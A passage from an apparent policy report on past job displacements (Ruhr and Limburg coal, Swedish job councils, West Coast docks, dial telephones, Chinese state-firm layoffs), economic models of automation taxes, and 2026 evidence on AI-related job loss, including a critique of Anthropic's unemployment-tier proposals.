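| Public cost | Well over €100 billion in coal subsidies, including other German coalfields | Hard to total, because it was spread over mine subsidies, pensions and grants to new employers |

West Germany had about 607,000 coal workers in 1957, most of them in the Ruhr, and about 253,000 in 1970. More than half of the jobs were gone before the government introduced its main early-retirement payments in 1972. Many of the men who left in those years found other work because the economy was booming.

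The decline after that was slower and more carefully managed. From 1970 to 2007, the workforce shrank by about 5 percent a year. That was at least twice as fast as ordinary retirement alone would allow, so early retirement and transfers had to cover the rest. In 2007 the federal government, two state governments, the mining company and the union agreed to end subsidized mining by 2018. The roughly 33,000 remaining workers had 11 years' notice, and the company avoided compulsory layoffs.

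In the mid-2000s, this protection cost the government about €2.5 billion a year for an industry with roughly 35,000 workers, or about €70,000 per worker per year. The regional grants cost a one-off €25,000 per job, but they did not guarantee that miners would get those jobs. The coal subsidies kept existing miners at work until they could retire. They may also have delayed the arrival of new industries, as did mining companies' reluctance to sell land to employers who might compete for their workers.

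The Ruhr had no modern university until Bochum opened in 1965, and the region now has well over 200,000 students. Yet unemployment in recent years has been around 10 percent in the Ruhr and close to 15 percent in the former mining city of Gelsenkirchen, compared with about 6 percent in Germany as a whole. Young people who would once have followed their fathers into the mines received no retirement payments, and they still live in a region with too few jobs.

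Limburg's mines closed much faster. The Netherlands had discovered a huge gas field in 1959 and no longer needed expensive coal. The government began the closures with a memorandum in December 1965 and set the policy for the remaining years with another in September 1969 (Hellemans, 1971, *Het gecoordineerde personeelsafvloeiingsbeleid voor de nog resterende jaren van het mijnsluitingsproces*). A committee to oversee the closures started work that month. The last miners came up from the Oranje-Nassau I mine on December 31, 1974, according to Canon van Nederland's *Coal and gas*.

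The unions at first concentrated on low pay. *Towards a just energy transition*, by the Dutch union organization CNV Internationaal, says they began to press for replacement jobs after mass protests by workers in Belgium. The state mining company, DSM, was already moving into chemicals and could offer some of its miners work there.

From 1965, the mines cut about 6,000 men a year, far too many for natural attrition alone. *Vijf jaar mijnsluiting en de gevolgen voor het personeel de periode 1965-1970*, a Dutch review of the first five years, reports that the cuts affected about one in four workers in southern Limburg and one in two in the eastern mining area. Only about half of the surplus miners had to find new jobs in the area, although planners had assumed that all of them would need new industrial jobs. About 10 percent went into local work schemes, and the other 40 percent retired or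 received an allowance until pension age.

The plan gave many older miners an income but not work. Rebuilding the economy also took much longer than closing the mines. IDDRI and Climate Strategies' *Coal Transition in the Netherlands* (2017) dates the region's conversion to 1965–1990, so it continued about 15 years after the last mine shut. Official unemployment in Limburg is now low, but the old mining towns have poorer health and more people on disability benefits than the country as a whole.

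Contractors and suppliers had less protection than the miners, and the Dutch review found no reliable information on what happened to them. *A Just Energy Transition?* (2025), from the Dutch social history institute IISG, reports that entire supply chains disappeared, leaving many workers unemployed. The private mine owners' treatment of miners is also disputed. According to DutchNews' *Former mining towns want compensation from private owners* (2025), the historian Marc Hermans says the owners did nothing for miners who lost their jobs, and seven mayors have backed his call for compensation. They include the mayor of Heerlen, which was one of the country's most prosperous towns when the mines were open.

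IDDRI's *Lessons from previous 'Coal Transitions'* concludes from several case studies that closures do much more damage when governments and companies react late. That is plausible, but we can't tell from Limburg and the Ruhr how much early planning helps. The Ruhr spread its closures over 60 years and still has high unemployment, while Limburg took nine years and has low unemployment. Differences between the German and Dutch economies could easily explain this.

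### Swedish job security councils

Most coal miners worked for a few large employers that the government could bargain with directly. In Sweden, employers and unions run permanent job security councils that help workers at many firms. The first large council for private-sector office workers began in 1974, and one for manual workers followed in 2004. Employers fund the councils through a levy, typically about 0.3 percent of payroll.

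The councils can start helping workers before they lose their jobs, because Swedish law requires employers to give one to six months' notice of a layoff, depending on length of service. A machinist given four months' notice can meet an adviser, apply for vacancies or begin a course while still earning his wages. Trade Adjustment Assistance, by contrast, often began only months after a layoff.

The councils often report that 80 to 90 percent of their clients find work within a year, but the OECD has estimated that about 85 percent of all displaced workers in Sweden do too, so the councils' figure doesn't show how much they help. The evidence for early notice is better. Jonas Cederlöf and three colleagues compared Swedish workers on either side of the age at which they qualified for longer notice, and found that those who got more notice spent less time out of work. But neither notice nor advice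 prevented the lasting losses that followed mass layoffs in Sweden.

For decades the councils served mainly permanent employees at firms with union agreements. Temporary workers usually did not qualify, although they were often the first to lose their jobs. A 2022 reform extended basic help to many of the people the councils had left out.

### The West Coast dock agreement

By the late 1950s, shipping companies on the American West Coast wanted to use more machinery and drop union rules that limited load sizes and required extra workers. In the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of 1960, the dockworkers' union accepted these changes in return for a share of the savings.

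The employers paid about $5 million a year into a fund for five and a half years. They agreed that no fully registered longshoreman would be laid off because of the new methods, and they guaranteed these men a minimum weekly income if machinery reduced their hours. The fund also paid older men a lump sum when they retired and encouraged some to leave early, so the workforce could shrink through attrition.

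The income guarantee was never needed in those years because trade grew, partly through military shipments to Vietnam, and the registered men had enough work. In 1966 the fund distributed about $13 million it had set aside for the guarantee but not used. Shipping containers, which needed far fewer dockworkers, spread mainly after 1966. In 1971 the union went on strike for 134 days, partly over who would load the containers, and the next contract included a new pay guarantee.

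Like the coal closures, this is a case history. There is no similar group of ports that mechanized without such a deal, so researchers cannot separate the agreement's effect from that of growing trade. The dockworkers also had more bargaining power than typical office or factory workers, because they could stop most of the coast's shipping and their union helped control hiring.

The original agreement left out partly registered longshoremen, known as B men, who got work only after the fully registered men had chosen jobs. B men had no income guarantee until the 1972 contract, which promised them 18 hours' pay a week, half the guarantee for fully registered men. Casual workers, who filled in on busy days, had no guarantee.

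## Models and historical measures of how speed changes the damage

The West Coast docks and the Ruhr's mines both relied on attrition to cut jobs with few or no layoffs. This works only if the number of jobs falls slowly enough.

### When attrition is not enough

Take an occupation of 100,000 people in which 4 percent leave each year to retire or do other work. If demand is steady, employers hire 4,000 people a year to replace them. If demand falls by less than 4 percent a year, they can simply hire fewer. Only when it falls faster do they have to lay people off:

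layoffs in a year = (percentage fall in demand − percentage who leave) × workforce at the start of the year

| Yearly fall in demand | Left by attrition over five years | New hires | Layoffs | Workforce after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 18,836 | 4,709 | 0 | 85,873 |
| 8% | 17,046 | 0 | 17,046 | 65,908 |
| 20% | 13,446 | 0 | 53,786 | 32,768 |

If employment falls by 3 percent a year, employers lay off no one, but they hire fewer than 5,000 people over five years instead of 20,000, so the whole loss falls on would-be entrants. If it falls by 8 percent a year, 8,000 jobs disappear in the first year. Employers cut half of them by not replacing the 4,000 people who leave anyway, and the other half by laying off 4,000 more. A 20 percent decline is two and a half times as fast as an 8 percent decline but causes more than three times as many layoffs.

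A faster decline causes more layoffs even if the occupation ends up the same size. If it shrinks to 60,000 workers over 13 years, attrition could account for the whole loss. If it shrinks to that size at 8 percent a year, employers would lay off about 20,000 people, and at 20 percent a year, about 32,000.

The 4 percent figure is realistic for recent American history. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, estimate that about 2.7 percent of workers in automated routine jobs moved to unaffected work each year. They allow another 2 percent for older workers retiring and younger ones starting elsewhere, for a total of 4.7 percent. For factory jobs that competed with Chinese imports, the total was 3.8 percent. But attrition may slow when it would help most, because people are less likely to quit when other jobs are scarce.

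### How far old skills carry over

People can leave a shrinking occupation faster when their skills are useful elsewhere. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) compares the spread of electricity and assembly lines in American factories after 1900 with the spread of computers and communications technology after 1980. It uses census records of working-age men to track employment in the occupations that each technology helped most.

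After 1900, factory occupations grew quickly, and men over 30 moved into them almost as readily as younger men. After 1980, pay in computer-intensive occupations rose within a decade, but employment in them did not grow faster than in other occupations until after 2000, and almost all of the growth came from men under 30. Slow adoption of computers cannot explain this delay on its own, because pay would then have risen slowly too.

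Adão and colleagues argue that the difference lay in the skills required. They scored occupations by how much manual, routine and cognitive work each involved. Factory occupations resembled other jobs of their time, while computer-intensive ones were very different. A farmhand in 1900 could learn to work on an assembly line more easily than a machinist in 1980 could become a scientist. The evidence for 1900 is weaker because the researchers had to use modern descriptions of each occupation.

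In their model, a new technology raises pay in the occupations that use it. If skills carry over from other occupations, existing workers move in and the extra pay soon disappears. If skills don't carry over, the higher pay lasts and encourages young people to train for the new work, so employment in those occupations grows only as young workers replace older ones. If one worker in 36 retires each year, as the model assumes, and only the replacements take up the new work, about a quarter of the change is complete after 10 years and about two-thirds after 40.

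The researchers measure how slow a transition is by how much of it existing workers miss:

missed change = long-run change − average change existing workers can expect to see before they retire

In the model, workers already present when computers arrived missed about half of the change, while those present in 1900 missed almost none. Making it easier for young people to train would speed up the change but would not by itself help older workers move.

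In this study, a "slow" transition means that workers adjust slowly, even if the technology arrives fast. The study follows occupations that gained from technology, so it does not measure what happened to people who lost their jobs. In a later summary, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2025) conclude that giving workers relevant skills will be the main challenge with AI too.

Retraining can become a bottleneck. In *Too Fast to Adjust*, Levy Yeyati (2026) models an economy with a limited number of training places. Suppose 20,000 people lose their jobs and courses can take 2,000 a year. If the losses are spread over ten years, everyone gets a place within a year. If they all come within two years, 16,000 people will then be waiting, and clearing the queue will take another eight years. In the model, some of those who wait give up work for good, so faster automation does more lasting harm even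 if it eliminates no more jobs overall. In *Too Old to Adjust*, Levy Yeyati (2026) adds that this harm grows as the workforce ages, because older workers are more likely to give up work and less likely to finish retraining. These results are theoretical, and a government that could quickly add good courses would avoid some of the harm.

### The case for slowing automation

If jobs disappear faster than workers can move, a government could try to slow the change with a temporary tax on automation. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, such a tax works because a person whose job a machine can do earns no more than the machine costs:

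wage in an automated job = (1 + tax rate) × cost of doing the same work by machine

If a machine does an hour's work for $20, a person can earn at most $20 for the same work. A 10 percent tax on the machine's work raises that limit to $22. As people move to other work, fewer benefit from the tax, so the government should phase it out.

The best tax on automation depends on whether workers can save and borrow, and on whether they share the risk of being among the last to move. Across four combinations of these assumptions, Lehr and Restrepo find that the best tax on the machines that replaced routine jobs in the United States from the mid-1980s would have started at 7 to 16 percent, though their introduction gives a narrower range of 7.5 to 10 percent. If workers could save, the best policy would have delayed automation by four or five years so that they could prepare. If they lived from paycheck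 to paycheck, the tax would have followed their loss of income more closely.

The argument also assumes that the government cannot easily pay displaced workers directly. If it could, the best tax would be zero, because payments would help those workers without holding back production. But officials may struggle to tell who lost work to a machine, as they struggled to tell who lost work to imports under Trade Adjustment Assistance. More generous benefits for everyone on a low income would reach many people whom automation had not affected, and might lead some of them to work less.

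Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, make a different argument for a tax, one that does not depend on wanting to redistribute income. A displaced worker's income falls at first and later partly recovers. She would like to borrow to get through the bad years, but lenders refuse. A firm deciding when to automate considers its own profits and the market interest rate, but not how badly she needs her wages now. Firms therefore automate too quickly, even by the standard of economic efficiency. If displaced workers could borrow freely, this reason for a tax would disappear.

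Their best tax starts at about 5 percent, rises to 6.5 or 7 percent over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years instead of 16 to get halfway to its final level. The table compares the two policies' effects on welfare, measured as an equivalent change in lifetime consumption. The ranges cover different assumptions about saving and risk.

| Effect of the best temporary tax | Lehr and Restrepo | Beraja and Zorzi |
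|---|---|---|
| Workers in automated jobs | +2 to +4 points | +0.80% |
| Other workers | −1 to −2 points | −0.19% |
| Later generations | Not separated | −0.08% |

Beraja and Zorzi estimate an overall gain of 0.20 percent. In an earlier draft of *Inefficient Automation* (2022), they put it at 4 percent, 20 times as much, so the size of the gain depends heavily on the details of the model. But helping displaced workers as much with wage supplements instead could be expensive, because the government would have to pay each of them about $19,000 on average, or $1.1 trillion in total.

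*Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2017) also finds that governments should tax robots temporarily, while the current generations of routine workers are still in the workforce.

The main drawback of delay is that cheaper production arrives later. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that if the technology for automating routine jobs had improved half as fast, welfare would have been 0.42 percent lower, even with no tax. A tax raises money that the government can give back to households, while slower invention does not. Their argument therefore supports delaying the use of machines, but not research.

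It is hard to tell how these results apply to AI. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, automation raises consumption by only 5.3 percent over 40 years, so people lose little when it is delayed. They would lose more if a technology with much larger benefits were delayed. But Beraja and Zorzi also found that slowing automation helped more when pay in automated jobs fell behind faster. Neither model includes foreign competitors that automate without paying the tax. The AI company Anthropic (2026) says it would support rules to manage the pace of displacement if disruption reached the level of a recession. It wants the rules to apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to the rest.

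### How fast American jobs have changed

The economists David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers used census data to measure how much each occupation's share of American employment had changed since 1880. They found that the years from 1990 to 2017 were less disruptive than any earlier period they studied. In the earlier periods, for example, farming fell from about 41 percent of American employment in 1900 to 4 percent in 1970. Its share shrank by a little over 3 percent a year, slow enough for attrition to cover much of the loss.

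But the China shock happened during the calm years after 1990. Occupations can change slowly across a country while a few towns lose their main source of work within a decade. National measures of occupational change are therefore a poor guide to how much damage to expect.

AT&T's telephone network also automated slowly overall but abruptly in each place. Almon Strowger invented automatic switching in 1889. AT&T tested its own equipment in the early 1900s without success and installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. About 32 percent of its network was on dial by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. The last operators to connect local calls by hand, on California's Santa Catalina Island, stopped in June 1978.

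Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the early delay to how closely the operators' work was tied to the rest of AT&T's system. Besides connecting calls, operators recorded them for billing and helped lost callers, so AT&T had to find other ways to do those jobs. It also needed new telephones, directories and wiring, and had to teach customers to dial. Callers had asked for an exchange by name, so engineers put letters on the dial to let them spell the start of the name.

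The later delay had more to do with the size of each market. In a network with *n* subscribers, the number of possible connections is:

*n* × (*n* − 1) ÷ 2

A telephone exchange with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible connections between pairs of subscribers. One with 2,000 has about 2 million, which a few operators could handle. Machines therefore saved far more in big cities. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least partly switched to dial, compared with 7 percent of those outside the largest 500.

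Regulators let AT&T charge more after it invested in equipment, which gave it a reason to automate, although being a regulated monopoly might also have made it slow to cut costs. AT&T took 59 years to finish automating after Norfolk. The state-run telephone systems in Britain and Australia took even longer, at 64 years (1912 to 1976) and 79 years (1912 to 1991).

Feigenbaum and Gross expect similar obstacles where AI takes over a task that many other tasks depend on, and faster adoption where it can do a task without other changes, as in detecting card fraud. Slow adoption of dial nationally did not guarantee workers time to adjust. Turnover among telephone operators was high enough to absorb a gradual decline in jobs, but a city's switch to dial eliminated nearly half of their jobs at once.

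### China's state-firm layoffs

China's state firms cut jobs much faster than American farming did. The firms had given urban workers secure jobs, housing and health care, and many had kept more staff than they needed. In the 1990s, competition from private and foreign firms left many of them losing money. In 1997 the government decided to keep the most important ones and let the rest merge, restructure or close. State employment fell from about 110 million in 1997 to about 72 million in 2002, or roughly 8 percent a year. Part of the fall came from changes in ownership and in how officials counted workers.

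Qian (2026), in *Boarding China's Last Bus*, reports that more than 24 million people had lost state-sector jobs by the end of 1999, and that 7 to 9 million lost them nearly every year from 1998 to 2000. The government later counted about 28 million layoffs from state firms between 1998 and 2003. Qian's rate would produce most of that total in three years, so her yearly figures may include people still out of work from earlier years.

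Many laid-off workers did not at first count as unemployed. From 1998, firms placed them in re-employment service centers, which paid a living allowance and social insurance contributions for up to three years. The centers offered training and help finding work. The government, the firm and other funds, such as unemployment insurance, were each supposed to pay a third of the cost, but struggling firms often could not afford their share. From 2001, the government began replacing the centers with ordinary unemployment insurance.

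The economists John Giles, Albert Park and Fang Cai surveyed five large Chinese cities, including Shenyang in the northeast, at the end of 2001. During the restructuring, unemployment had reached double figures in all five, and the share of people in the labor force had fallen. Older workers and women did worst. Public aid reached few of those who lost jobs, and most relied on their families. Fenglian Du and Xiao-yuan Dong found in 2009 that women also stayed out of work longer than men.

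China's economy was booming, but many of the new jobs were far from the old ones. The population of the Pearl River Delta, next to Hong Kong, grew from 20 million to 43 million between 1991 and 2001 as factories opened there. Many of them hired young migrants from the countryside. A 45-year-old machinist in Shenyang had little chance of getting such a job, and taking one might have meant leaving his home and family.

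The northeast, the center of China's heavy industry, suffered most. Qian reports that Liaoning province was laying off nearly 1,700 people a day. In Tiexi, an industrial district of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost their jobs. Life expectancy in China as a whole kept rising, unlike in Russia after the Soviet collapse, but there could have been extra deaths in places like Tiexi that don't show up in a national average.

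The northeast's share of China's population fell from 8.66 percent in 1990 to 7.9 percent in 2016, and the region contained half of the 68 Chinese cities that shrank continuously into the 2010s. The layoffs probably explain only part of this, because birth rates in the region had long been below the national average and some of its cities were already losing people in the 1990s.

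## Early evidence on AI job loss and the plans to cushion it

AI has so far caused no American job losses comparable to those in China's state firms, which shed about 8 percent of their jobs a year during restructuring. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, low by historical standards, and companies have blamed AI for only a small share of layoffs. The clearest sign of damage is among people in their early 20s, who are getting fewer jobs in occupations where AI can do much of the work.

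### The American job market in late 2026

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, although analysts had expected them to add about 90,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The unemployment rate still fell by a tenth of a percentage point, but only because the labor force shrank by about 178,000 people that month. It had shrunk by 1 million over the year.

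The labor force is roughly 170 million people, so counting that whole million as unemployed would raise the rate to about 4.6 percent. That rate would be too high, because many of them probably retired or left the country. Nothing in the figures ties the decline to AI, either. But the official rate also stayed steady in the British coalfields while miners stopped looking for work, so a low rate is weak evidence that nobody is being pushed out of work.

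Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 60,000 a year. Employers displaced roughly 2.5 million Americans a year between 2023 and 2025, so AI would be the stated reason for about one displacement in forty.

That count could be too low. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that the count covers only announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI, so it leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink by attrition. In June, Goldman's model put the net loss in affected industries at about 11,000 jobs a month, more than twice the average pace of the announced layoffs.

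The count could also be too high, because a company may prefer to blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 announced cuts attributed to AI in May and only 1,265 in October. AI's ability to do office work did not decline over those five months, so the figures must partly reflect a few large announcements and the reasons employers choose to give. Andy Challenger of the same firm also suggests that companies are moving money from salaries to AI whether or not AI can do the work.

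Goldman also estimates that construction employment linked to data centers is 319,000 jobs above its earlier trend. These jobs do not make up for the layoffs, because few laid-off graphic designers will become electricians and the construction work ends when the buildings are finished.

In August, Goldman described AI's effects as limited to a narrow set of industries and workers. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that by late October, Goldman's analysts also saw them in finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

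People who lose jobs in exposed occupations, where AI could help with many of the tasks, seem to have a harder time finding work than other displaced workers. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a Goldman study of workers displaced since 2025. Those from exposed jobs took about a month longer to find work and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. Goldman had found effects of similar size after earlier technological changes, using data that go back to 1979. But some of these workers may have lost their jobs for reasons other than AI. For example, a software company that hired too many people during the pandemic might have laid them off anyway, and they would then have been competing for work with many others who had the same skills.

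### Young workers in exposed occupations

Most of the debate about young workers starts with *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study that the Stanford economists released in August 2025 and updated a year later. It uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, and divides occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks a large language model could help with.

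Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. For every 100 young workers in the exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, 19 percent fewer than the 110 there would have been if those jobs had kept pace with the rest. A year earlier, the gap was 15 percent. About half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, and the rest comes from the decline in the exposed ones.

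Older workers show no comparable gap, and the study found no sign of widespread displacement across the economy. Employment at the sampled firms grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

The gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people rather than laying more off. Reduced hiring is also how German factories adjusted to robots and how the English bootmaking craft declined. A hiring slowdown also shows up first in this age group simply because almost everyone who was 22 to 25 in late 2022 has since turned 26. Base pay in exposed jobs has not diverged, whereas handloom weavers' pay collapsed long before their jobs disappeared.

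The pattern of losses fits AI as a cause fairly well. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, but was flat or rising where people mostly use it as an aid. The gap remained when the researchers left out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allowed for remote work and each occupation's sensitivity to rising interest rates. They also cite government administrative data that show a similar pattern by age and industry.

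Other results give less support to the idea that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when the comparison accounts for each occupation's education requirements, and more and less exposed occupations were already on somewhat different trends before ChatGPT. National surveys also show a smaller gap than ADP's records do. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the same economists' summary of the update, adds that estimates adjusted for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how the analysis is set up. The economists call their findings descriptive, not proof of cause.

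Timing is another objection. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* points out that the decline began right after ChatGPT's release, before most companies knew how to use it, so AI is an unlikely explanation for much of the decline in early 2023. The objection is weaker for the later widening, which continued through mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked.

Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* summarizes work with the Budget Lab at Yale, which found that the mix of occupations across the whole labor market stayed mostly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. This is compatible with the Stanford results, because workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs are too small a group to shift the national mix much.

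Goldman's study found that, among people displaced from exposed jobs, those under 35 took about three weeks longer than other displaced workers to return to full-time work, while those 35 and over took about five weeks longer. This is compatible with the Stanford gap, which consists mostly of people who never got a job rather than people who lost one. Young people can be worse off when entering the workforce and still recover faster than older workers after a layoff.

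### The case for a fast transition and the case for a slow one

AI's ability to do paid work has improved much faster than employment figures have changed. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, the company's newest public model. Two other leading models scored about 21 percent.

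A rise of that size can matter more to employers than it first appears, because someone has to check the work and redo the failures:

human time per project = time to check the result + (1 − success rate) × time to do the project by hand

Suppose a project takes ten hours by hand, checking an AI's attempt takes two hours, and a person redoes the project if the attempt fails. At a success rate of 2.5 percent, using AI takes an average of 11.75 hours of human time, which is longer than doing the project by hand. At 21 percent it takes 9.9 hours, which saves almost nothing. At 41.3 percent it takes 7.9 hours, and at 80 percent it would take 4. AI can therefore improve for years with almost no effect on jobs and then start to save labor quickly.

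Adopting AI also takes less new equipment than adopting earlier machines did. AT&T had to replace its customers' telephones before it could replace its operators, but an office that already has computers can start using an AI model in an afternoon. By the latest Census Bureau figures, 25.0 percent of American workplaces use AI and 28.2 percent expect to within six months. Lichtenberg notes that adoption is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months ago.

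Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think people and organizations will determine how quickly its effects are felt. In medicine, for example, AI might speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. They also see a widening gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended tasks. In their own tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced.

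Two of these researchers, Narayanan and Kapoor, had made a similar argument a year earlier in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which also changed society greatly but took time to spread. They argue that adoption lags decades behind invention in fields where mistakes can kill people.

Slow national adoption would not protect every worker, as telephone operators found when their own cities switched to dial. AI use is already very uneven. More than 60 percent of workplaces in computing and publishing have adopted it, while adoption growth has slowed among workplaces with fewer than ten employees. A call center could replace most of its staff within months even if hospitals and law firms take decades to change.

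Employment data cannot yet settle the question. The Stanford figures end in June 2026 and Goldman's in October, so neither can show what employers will do with models that became available in November.

### Exposed workers who would struggle to adapt

The harm from AI will also depend on who loses work. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, scored 356 occupations on how well their workers could cope with losing a job. The index combines workers' readily available savings, their age, local population density, and how well their skills transfer to occupations expected to grow.

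| Group | Workers | Typical occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed quarter of jobs | 37.1 million | Office and professional work |
| Of these, above-average capacity to adapt | 26.5 million | Software developers, lawyers, financial managers |
| Of these, in the bottom quarter for capacity to adapt | 6.1 million | Office clerks, secretaries, receptionists |

About 86 percent of the 6.1 million are women. Most work as office clerks, secretaries, receptionists or medical secretaries. The total is sensitive to small changes in method because each occupation is counted whole or not at all, and there are 2.5 million office clerks alone. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, apply the index to 300 occupations and get 3.3 million. An average for a whole occupation also hides differences between, say, a 30-year-old network architect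 in San Francisco and a 56-year-old one who has spent his career at a single small firm.

The index draws on evidence from past displacement, and several features of AI could make that evidence misleading.

#### Office work instead of factory work

Local death rates rose after factory job losses but not after other job losses. Most of those other jobs were in construction, shops and services, so the comparison is a poor guide to whether office workers such as claims adjusters and payroll clerks would be safer if they lost secure, well-paid jobs for good.

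Another reason for doubt is that the strongest evidence on deaths after layoffs concerns men, and several studies found little or no effect on women. If AI mainly displaced female clerks, the death rates from Pennsylvania's steel and factory towns would probably overstate the deaths that followed. The telephone operators are a closer match, but researchers studied what happened to their jobs, not their health.

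The political effects of AI job loss may also differ from those of past displacement. In Sweden, low-skilled people who feared losing their jobs were more likely to support the radical right, but high-skilled people with the same fear were not. Nobody knows yet how a large group of displaced accountants or programmers would vote.

#### A shock spread across the country

Every American metropolitan area has clerical workers, whereas most commuting zones had no coal miners. Manning and colleagues estimate that workers who are highly exposed to AI and have little capacity to adapt make up 2.4 to 6.9 percent of employment, depending on the metropolitan area. The shares are highest in smaller places, including college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois.

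This could spare most towns the worst of what happened in mining villages, where shops and suppliers failed along with the main employer. It also leaves regional aid with fewer obvious targets. The investment grants that worked in Britain and Germany went to areas clearly worse off than the rest of the country.

The benefit of having a college nearby may not carry over to AI job losses either. Industrial cities with more graduates recovered better partly because finance, education and research were growing. Those fields are among the most exposed to AI, and universities also employ many clerks, whose work is exposed too.

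#### Many occupations at once

When dial telephones eliminated operators' jobs, other offices were hiring typists and secretaries. A secretary who loses her job to AI might apply to be a receptionist or an office clerk, but AI could be reducing those jobs too. Manning and colleagues warn that their index works best when related occupations remain stable. If AI affects a whole group of related occupations, the number of available jobs may matter more than the worker's own characteristics.

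In that case, past estimates of lost earnings could be too low, because most are based on people who lost a job while employers elsewhere were hiring, and losses grow when jobs are scarce. Retraining would also be harder to plan, because a course takes a year or more and AI might become able to do the new job before the course ends. But a technology that lowers the cost of many services at once could also raise demand for other work, as cheap yarn raised demand for weavers.

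#### Savings and moving

Workers highly exposed to AI are on average better prepared to lose a job than the factory workers of the 2000s were. Many have savings and degrees and live in large cities. In Goldman's older data, younger, college-educated and urban workers displaced by technology lost about half as much in earnings over ten years as other workers it displaced.

Savings let people search longer for a suitable job, but they don't replace a career that no longer exists. A displaced lawyer may still have a mortgage and school fees that she took on at her old income. Moving will probably help less than it helped the Norwegian milkmaids or the southern farmworkers who went north, because both groups left shrinking rural work for cities that were short of workers. If AI does the same tasks everywhere, a displaced bookkeeper in Ohio has little reason to expect more bookkeeping jobs in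 Texas.

### Anthropic's unemployment tiers

Governments and companies have begun planning for larger losses. In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework that links American policy to the unemployment rate.

| Tier | Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5% | Investment accounts for every American, wage insurance, tax credits for firms that retain and redeploy staff, training tied to employers |
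| 2 | About 10% | Automatic extensions of unemployment insurance, payments to people whose benefits have run out and to entrants who cannot find work, aid for hard-hit industries, rules on the pace of displacement |
| 3 | Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, with new taxes, a universal basic income and public investment funds among the options to study |

Some of these proposals have good evidence behind them. Wage insurance paid for itself among American workers near 50, and training tied to employers raised earnings in randomized trials, though mostly for applicants who had passed a screening. If unemployment insurance were extended automatically in each recession, workers wouldn't have to wait for Congress to act.

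The unemployment rate is a less convincing trigger. Since 1948 the monthly American rate has reached 10 percent only in 1982–83, 2009 and 2020. It stayed between about 4 and 6 percent in the years before the Great Recession when Chinese imports did the most damage to factory towns. A similar shock from AI would not trigger Tier 2. Anthropic says governments should also watch wages, underemployment and the share of people in the labor force, but it sets no thresholds for them.

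Young people could also get little help before Tier 2. Their losses are already visible at 4 percent unemployment, but the framework would not pay entrants who can't find work until that tier. Before then they would mainly have the investment accounts, which grow slowly. An account that starts with $1,000 and earns 5 percent a year would hold about $1,630 after ten years, less than two weeks' pay for a typical full-time worker. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts would not cushion job losses in the near term. The tax credits for keeping existing staff might make things harder for entrants, as German firms' retraining of their own workers may have done.

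The rules on the pace of displacement would probably come too late. In the models that support slowing automation, a temporary tax starts when the machines arrive. By the time unemployment reached 10 percent, millions would already have lost their jobs.

Anthropic also has a financial interest in the outcome, because it sells the technology. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost of Tiers 1 and 2. Levies on AI use appear only in Tier 3, among measures the company says it is not yet ready to advocate, though it says it is willing to pay its fair share. Its condition that any limits on pace apply to every firm would also protect it from cheaper rivals. It recommends public investment in AI-powered job matching, which AI companies could sell, though the trials it cites found only modest effects. If the investment accounts held shares in AI companies, as Anthropic suggests, voters might become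 more reluctant to regulate those companies.

Anthropic's conflict of interest doesn't make its proposals wrong, and some of them run against its narrow interest. For example, it asks the government to require AI companies, including Anthropic, to report on how their products affect workers. Other companies have similar conflicts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has shown interest in a universal basic income, which would support people who lost their jobs without restricting the products that displaced them.

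### China's guidance on notice and pace

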